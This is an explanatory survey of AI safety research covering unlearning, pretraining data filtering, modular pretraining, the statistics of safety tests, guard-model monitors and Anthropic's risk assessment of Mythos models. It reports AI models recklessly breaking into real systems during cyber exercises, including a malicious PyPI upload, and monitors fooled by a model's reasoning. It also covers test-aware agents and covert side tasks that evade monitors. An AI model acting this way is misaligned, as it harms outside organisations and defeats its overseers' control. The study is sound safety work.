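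*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

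The evidence that this happens in practice is still mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' method on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the o3 result may depend on details of o3's training run. Researchers could learn more about traits by applying the same measurement to the trait-trained model and its equal-compute baseline. If the trait-trained model stayed honest even when it believed its grader rewarded lying, the training would have taught it more than how to score well with a grader.

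## Whether an unwanted capability can be removed instead of suppressed

Training a model to have good traits changes what it tends to do but leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. A developer could avoid this if the model never learned that knowledge, or if a later treatment erased it instead of suppressing it.

### How to tell removal from suppression

A model's answers can't show whether a capability is gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-word probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. But when both were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model,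 which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

A test for removal therefore has to measure how fast a model relearns. As with reverse fine-tuning in the counting models, the result means little without a comparison. Lee and colleagues score a treatment by

r = (P_treated − P_suppressed) / (P_never − P_suppressed),

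where each P is a model's performance on the unwanted subject after the same retraining. P_suppressed is for a model that has had only ordinary unlearning, and P_never is for one that never saw the subject. If these two reached 60% and 20%, and the treated model reached 30%, r would be 0.75, or three quarters of the way from suppression to removal.

The score applies only to the amount and kind of retraining the researchers tried. A treatment that damages a model's general ability to learn would also slow its relearning, so the researchers also have to check the model's other skills.

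### Unlearning, and copying the result into a fresh model

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a finished model lose one subject and keep the rest. A simple version minimises

L = L_retain − L_forget,

which improves the model's predictions on text it should keep and worsens them on text it should forget. Other versions push its predictions on the unwanted subject towards random guessing, or scramble its activations there. Lee and colleagues tried all three on Korean, and on multiplication and division in a model that also knew addition and subtraction. Each method largely suppressed the unwanted skill, and each model relearned it quickly.

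*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo existing techniques for making models resist tampering.

Lee and colleagues got much better results by adding distillation, which meant training a new model from random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The copy learned the useful skills but relearned the unwanted one far more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This is probably because the copy learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that remains in the old weights but doesn't affect those outputs.

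Training a copy from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version damages the unlearned model's weights θ and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

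The gains were less clear in a more realistic test, which used Gemma 2 2B and questions related to biological and cyber weapons. The treatment slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of documents in the main stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that matched the list. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute.

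O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice version just by picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. With answers scored this way, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

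The filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning the missing subject after 10,000 steps of training on it, or about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much training as the best earlier methods could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a treatment after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject.

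O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute, and note that the datasets and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. Even perfect filtering can make adding the capability no harder than teaching it from scratch.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented much of this, but the two defences together still failed against a combination of attacks. The researchers found no convincing benefit over filtering alone from adding documents full of false biology to the training data.

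A less complete filter gives a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. This cut the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and preserved their useful abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25%, a drop from 40% to 35% would cut the lead by a third. The remaining lead could come from documents that the filter missed or from ordinary science that helps answer the same questions.

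### Modules that can be switched off

Filtering removes a subject for everyone, including a laboratory that needs virology to develop vaccines. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this but would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) instead describes training one model that keeps each sensitive subject in its own removable part. AE Studio, a software company, did the work with Anthropic.

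Their method adds small modules to each layer of the network, one per sensitive subject. The output of such a layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the shared part, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared weights learn from it only part of the time. Most of what is specific to virology therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

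Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same prediction error. In a small trial on children's stories, a model without the module for one topic did as well on that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered stories did as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through. Both figures are well above zero because most of what a model needs to predict a story is general English.

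Their main experiment used models with 800 million weights and text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, even after the researchers retrained the models on the missing subjects. A model treated with unlearning recovered most of what it had lost. But this retraining used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, so it is a much weaker test of removal.

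The modules had a clear advantage when half the training data had no labels. On the removed subjects, the modular model performed about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed about as well as one 85% of the way through. Filtering treats unlabelled virology as general text, so the whole model learns from it. In the modular model, such text seems to change mainly the module that already specialises in virology. But Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document.

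Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. Larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms, as they note in their shorter account. They haven't tested whether the separation lasts after a model is fine-tuned into an assistant, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model.

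### Hacking skill without hacking data

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights released in October 2026. Because it planned to publish the weights, the company removed cyberattack material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of whether a model can exploit real software flaws.

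| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material removed | 81% |
| Same model trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still made about five sixths of the other version's improvement over K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the released model matched a leading Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

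The model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The base model could already have learned about hacking from its original pretraining text, and the removal wouldn't have erased that, so this was not a test of filtering from scratch.

K3's results suggest that a lack of training examples can limit a capability. The model did well on general tests but poorly at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder offers one possible explanation, based on a US official's accusation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained few examples of exploiting flaws. If this is right, the lack of examples held K3 back, and more training on other tasks later made up most of the difference.

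A fact about how a particular virus mutated appears in only a few documents, and a model can't work it out by reasoning. But to exploit a software flaw, a model has to understand code, notice what the programmer overlooked, run a test and learn from the error. Ordinary programming teaches all of these, so a filter that removed every source of the skill would also remove much of the model's ability to code. Anthropic calls this an unsolved problem for both filtering and modules, because some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

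### Why filtering doesn't fix bad propensities

A model doesn't need rare facts to insult someone or attempt a harmful request. Two research groups removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is true of tendencies like these but not of precise knowledge, which would explain why their own filter worked. Nobody has tested this by filtering both kinds of text from the same models' training data.

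Filtering can still shift a propensity. Tice and colleagues found that filtering text about AI helped, but adding stories about well-behaved AIs helped more. To change a propensity, a developer probably has more to gain from adding pretraining data than from filtering it.

### Whether safety from pretraining lasts and can be passed on

SafeLM is a model with 1.7 billion weights whose developers rewrote unsafe web pages as safe text, refusals and educational articles before pretraining. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. After pretraining, both models had the same safety training and were then trained on school mathematics. The table shows the average share of harmful requests each model fulfilled, and its average score on four tests of general ability before the mathematics training.

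| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 after learning from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

SafeLM stayed safe, but it was also a much weaker model. It scored 26.6% on a four-option general knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%, so it may have been unable to give some harmful answers.

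The model in the bottom row is better evidence, because it was as capable as SmolLM2 and still lost much less of its safety. To make it, Shang and colleagues had SmolLM2 write its own responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and trained it to match SafeLM's next-word probabilities at each step. The rate after mathematics was 15.5% when SmolLM2 learned from SafeLM's responses instead, and 15.8% when it learned from a model with only ordinary safety training. The benefit therefore depended both on learning from SafeLM and on training with SmolLM2's own responses.

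Less of the benefit carried over to larger models from another family. After mathematics training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had learned from SafeLM fulfilled 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for one that hadn't. In a separate test on SmolLM2, the benefit disappeared once a fifth or more of the later training data was harmful, although SafeLM remained much safer.

O'Brien and colleagues, however, found that filtered models from the group behind SafeLM didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. Minder and colleagues pretrained models on data that included comments in the voice of the character the models would later be trained to play. After further training on chemistry, these models kept much of their values but lost many of their refusals. Safety learned in pretraining can survive harmless further training better than ordinary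 safety training does, but how much survives depends on what the pretraining taught and on the later training.

Shang and colleagues also tried to transfer a lack of knowledge from one model to another by training Zephyr, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, to copy one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on biology text. Further training on mathematics raised Zephyr's score on the weapons-related biology questions only from 31.3% to 32.0%. The score of a version of Zephyr treated with unlearning rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

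This stability doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because fine-tuning on mathematics is a much milder test than retraining on biology. Zephyr also started from its old weights when it learned to imitate a less knowledgeable model. The bilingual model did the same, and it later relearned Korean quickly.

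## What the evidence allows a developer to guarantee

No training method makes a language model safe on every input, so a developer has to judge how much it can promise based on a finite set of tests. Statistics limit that promise even when the model passes every test.

### What a clean test proves

The rule of three limits what clean safety tests can prove, just as it limits what failed attempts can prove about a capability. If a tester draws n inputs independently and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 clean trials. If people then use the model ten million times, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 10,000 failures.

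Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses, that the model fails at rate p and that it fails half as often. A clean result multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on it multiplies the odds by about 1/14 if p is 1% and by 0.77 if p is 0.1%. If p is 0.001%, the odds hardly change. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds when p is below about 0.0014%. Ordinary test sets can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

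The trials also have to be independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test with 9,000 answers from each model but only 90 different prompts. If all 9,000 of a model's answers were safe, its failure rate on those prompts would probably be below 0.03%. Its failure rate on new prompts of the same kind could still be 3.3%, because the model might always fail on one prompt in 30 and the test might have missed all of those.

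Repeating prompts is still useful. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that testers who collect only one or a few answers per prompt can miss failures that appear when they collect 100.

### When real use differs from the test

Let T(x) be the chance that the test picks input x, U(x) the chance that x comes up in real use, and f(x) the chance that the model fails on it. If no input is more than M times as likely in use as in the test, then

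failure rate in use = Σ U(x) f(x) ≤ M · Σ T(x) f(x).

The sum on the right is the failure rate under test conditions, so after n clean trials the bound becomes 3M/n.

| Clean trials | Use matches the test | M = 10 | M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

For example, suppose a model complies with every harmful request in Zulu and refuses all others. Zulu makes up 0.1% of the harmful requests in the test and 5% of those in real use, so M is about 50. A test of 3,000 requests has a 5% chance of containing no Zulu, in which case the model passes but then complies with 5% of the harmful requests it gets in real use.

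If people can send inputs that the test could never have produced, such as text in an encoding invented later, M is infinite and the clean result gives no bound. The developer then needs evidence that the model's training generalises to such inputs. Kaur lists this as a separate condition from having enough trials and representative inputs. Passing has to reflect a general property of the model, a condition that a developer breaks by training on near-copies of the test.

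In practice nobody knows M, because nobody has a list of future inputs. Recent real traffic is usually the best guide, but it cannot include uses that don't exist yet.

### "The model refuses"

A developer can reasonably say that a model refuses at least 99.9% of requests like those in a large sample of harmful requests. This claim is about a propensity, so a large sample is the right kind of evidence. The requests should be new to the model, and the developer has to say what counts as a failure. In the test with 90 prompts, one model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, so the estimate depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

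The bound does not cover an attacker, who tries different wordings and then reuses the one that works. If each wording has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To make a claim about attackers, a developer needs to test the model with people or programs that search for failures as an attacker would.

Such a search can be much more informative than a fixed list of prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a search breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If one search doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. But a search that breaks both models 90% of the time provides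 no evidence when it is unsuccessful. Developers seldom know these rates, so they can't easily say how much evidence an unsuccessful search provides.

A developer's test results apply only to the weights it tested. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A company that sells fine-tuning could test the process itself. If it fine-tuned 60 copies on datasets representative of its customers' and all 60 still refused, up to 5% of customers' versions might have lost their refusals. It could also test each customer's version before allowing its use. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, so it can make the claim only about the version it released.

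### "The model cannot"

A model's refusals provide no evidence that it lacks a capability. Even many failed attempts prove little if the testers only typed requests. Kaur concludes that failing to elicit an output in a test is almost no evidence that every other method would fail too, whereas one reproduced success is strong evidence that the model can produce it.

A developer can get better evidence by retraining a copy of the model on the dangerous task and comparing its progress with that of a model that never learned the subject. The developer also has to specify how much retraining the claim covers. For example, the claim could be that the model doesn't regain the skill within 300 million tokens of training, the amount O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models largely withstood.

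If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer has to test it with a larger fine-tuning budget than the service allows. If they can download the weights, they can train for as long as they can afford, with better data and methods than the testers had. The developer can then claim only that restoring the capability takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Filtering the pretraining data can support this claim for some kinds of knowledge. Unlike a claim about refusals, this claim can remain true after the weights are public.

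### "The model will behave well as an agent"

This is the hardest claim to support by counting. Each trial is a whole task, and the situations an agent meets depend on what it did earlier, so a tester can't draw them from a list. Long tasks also take a lot of model time. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic examined agent runs that each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A test of 3,000 runs of that length would take at least 30,000 hours of model time, and even with no failures it couldn't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

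An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, passing many tests won't bound how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. A developer therefore needs records of real use under supervision, tests that the training did not target, and protections that still work when the model misbehaves.

Further training can change an agent's behavior without anyone intending it, so each fine-tuned version needs new tests. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also remove the monitoring and give the agent any tools they like. The developer then controls neither the model's tendencies nor the setting it runs in, and has no basis for a general guarantee about its behavior.

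### How Anthropic argued for Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether the model might do serious harm on its own initiative within the company. It considers six ways the model could do this, such as hiding flaws in code or copying its own weights to an outside server.

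The argument relies mainly on two claims, that the model was unlikely to attempt such harm and that safeguards would probably catch or limit an attempt. It makes little use of claims that the model was incapable, because Anthropic thought the model might be capable of every task involved if it could work unmonitored and try repeatedly. Anthropic rated the strength of each reason separately, as either "moderate" or "weak". It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic considered this its best-aligned model so far, but the risk was higher because the model was more capable and had more freedom to act.

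Two moderate protections can together provide strong protection if they fail independently. In a hypothetical case, if a model has a 5% chance of attempting some harm and monitoring has a 20% chance of missing it, the chance of undetected harm is 1%. If whatever leads the model to attempt the harm also makes the monitor miss it, the chance could approach 5%.

Apart from occasional reckless ways around obstacles, Anthropic found no tendency that would much increase the risk. It considered three explanations:

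- The model had no other dangerous tendencies.
- The model had them and hid them.
- The model had them, but the tests did not bring them out.

As evidence against the second explanation, Anthropic cited tests in which the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The model succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. For most of these tests, Anthropic did not fine-tune the model to do its best, and it acknowledged that the model could have held back.

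Anthropic's evidence against the third was monitored use by its own staff. This evidence is better than an artificial test because it comes from the setting where the harm would occur. Anthropic accepted that risk remained if that use changed, for instance through a new tool that brought out behaviour nobody had seen. Such a change would suddenly make M very large.

In a test of its auditing process, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The auditors missed the problem, although they had succeeded in earlier exercises. The company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred.

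Anthropic also warned that the assessment would not automatically apply to similar later models, because alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning". For the same reason, a customer could not rely on the assessment for a fine-tuned version of the model.

### Monitors and unfamiliar failures

A developer that expects some failures can add a monitor, but the monitor also has to generalise to failures missing from its training data. Outsiders can't easily test this on commercial monitors, because they don't know which failures the training data included. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guard models (classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe). Their benchmark, MOOD, has about 85,000 labelled training conversations, and they test the models on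 seven kinds of failure left out of that training set.

They also added two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures how surprising a conversation is to a model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far the guard model's activations are from their usual range on safe conversations. The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ · S_unfamiliar,

where λ sets how much unfamiliarity counts. The table gives the share of failures caught by monitors built on a model with 9 billion weights. Each monitor's threshold wrongly flags 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

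| Type of failure | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar types | 31.3% | 39.2% |

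Out of 10,000 failures, the guard model would miss about 920 if all were familiar types and about 6,870 if they were spread evenly over the unfamiliar types. The detectors would reduce the second number to about 6,080. These figures don't predict how a commercial monitor would perform, because the averages depend on which seven types the researchers chose and larger monitors did better. The failures involving tools and code are still a reason for caution, because agents work in those settings.

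More varied training data helped with only some types. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the unfamiliar types and tested them on the seventh. On most types, these models did about as well as the pooled alarms of separate monitors, each trained on one added type.

The detectors also raise false alarms, since most unfamiliar conversations are harmless. With the activation detector, the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's data lowered this to 7.6%. A developer can fix such errors with little data, but only after someone has checked examples of the new kind of conversation.

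### Agents that entered real systems

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models faced an unfamiliar situation during cybersecurity exercises and broke into real organisations' computers. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a fictional target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

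In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that everything was a simulation. Anthropic published a first account in July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and after closer study concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

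Anthropic's tests before release did not predict this failure. None of them had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution. Clean results from other tests, however many, could not have bounded the failure rate in that situation.

Follow-up experiments suggest that the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real but didn't act on it. Separate copies of Mythos 5, given each piece of evidence alone, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% when three more of the model's turns followed. The model's own recent actions weakened the effect of the instruction, much as a harmful opening can weaken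 a chat model's refusal.

The incidents are weaker evidence about why the training failed. Anthropic found no single cause, but suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in one. If so, the problem was that a habit that did no damage in training generalised too far and carried over to the real internet. A developer also can't use the incidents to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use, where few users ask a model to attack a computer.

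Such behaviour could also cause harm without the configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it again took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The improvement is encouraging, but these rates don't measure how often the newer models would attack real systems. The program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run, the model's output correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

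The case also shows how two protections can fail together. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the activity as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Other safeguards, including the filters missing from the exercise, would have blocked the attack.

### Training models to be cautious

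If unfamiliar situations are inevitable, a developer could train a model to notice them and act carefully. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered table. If it later finds a vase in the way, it can't determine from its training data whether breaking the vase matters. Plaut proposes that an agent in this position should ask for help and take a safe action, such as doing nothing, until help arrives.

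The agent first has to notice that something is different. Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. One of the best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to ask the longer a level took. This worked because running to the wall did no harm, so it would be a poor safeguard for an agent whose first mistake could be disastrous.

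Supervisors are also scarce. If agents performed a million tasks a day and asked for help on 1% of them, answering at five minutes per request would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days. A misaligned agent might not ask at all. Plaut accepts this and intends the method to be part of training a model to be aligned, not a way to catch one that isn't.

Anthropic had tried something similar before the incidents, building training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarding the model only for accepting this and not trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and staff found the model trained without them more usable. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake.

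In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale of 1 to 10 where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 scored 4, and the checkpoint both were trained from scored 6. This suggests that practice at stopping carries over to new scenarios, at least simulated ones. The tasks may not explain the whole difference, because the released model's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

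A rule to ask for help when unsure might not have prevented the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 briefly considered that the internet might be real, which should have made it stop, but it then convinced itself that the internet was not real.
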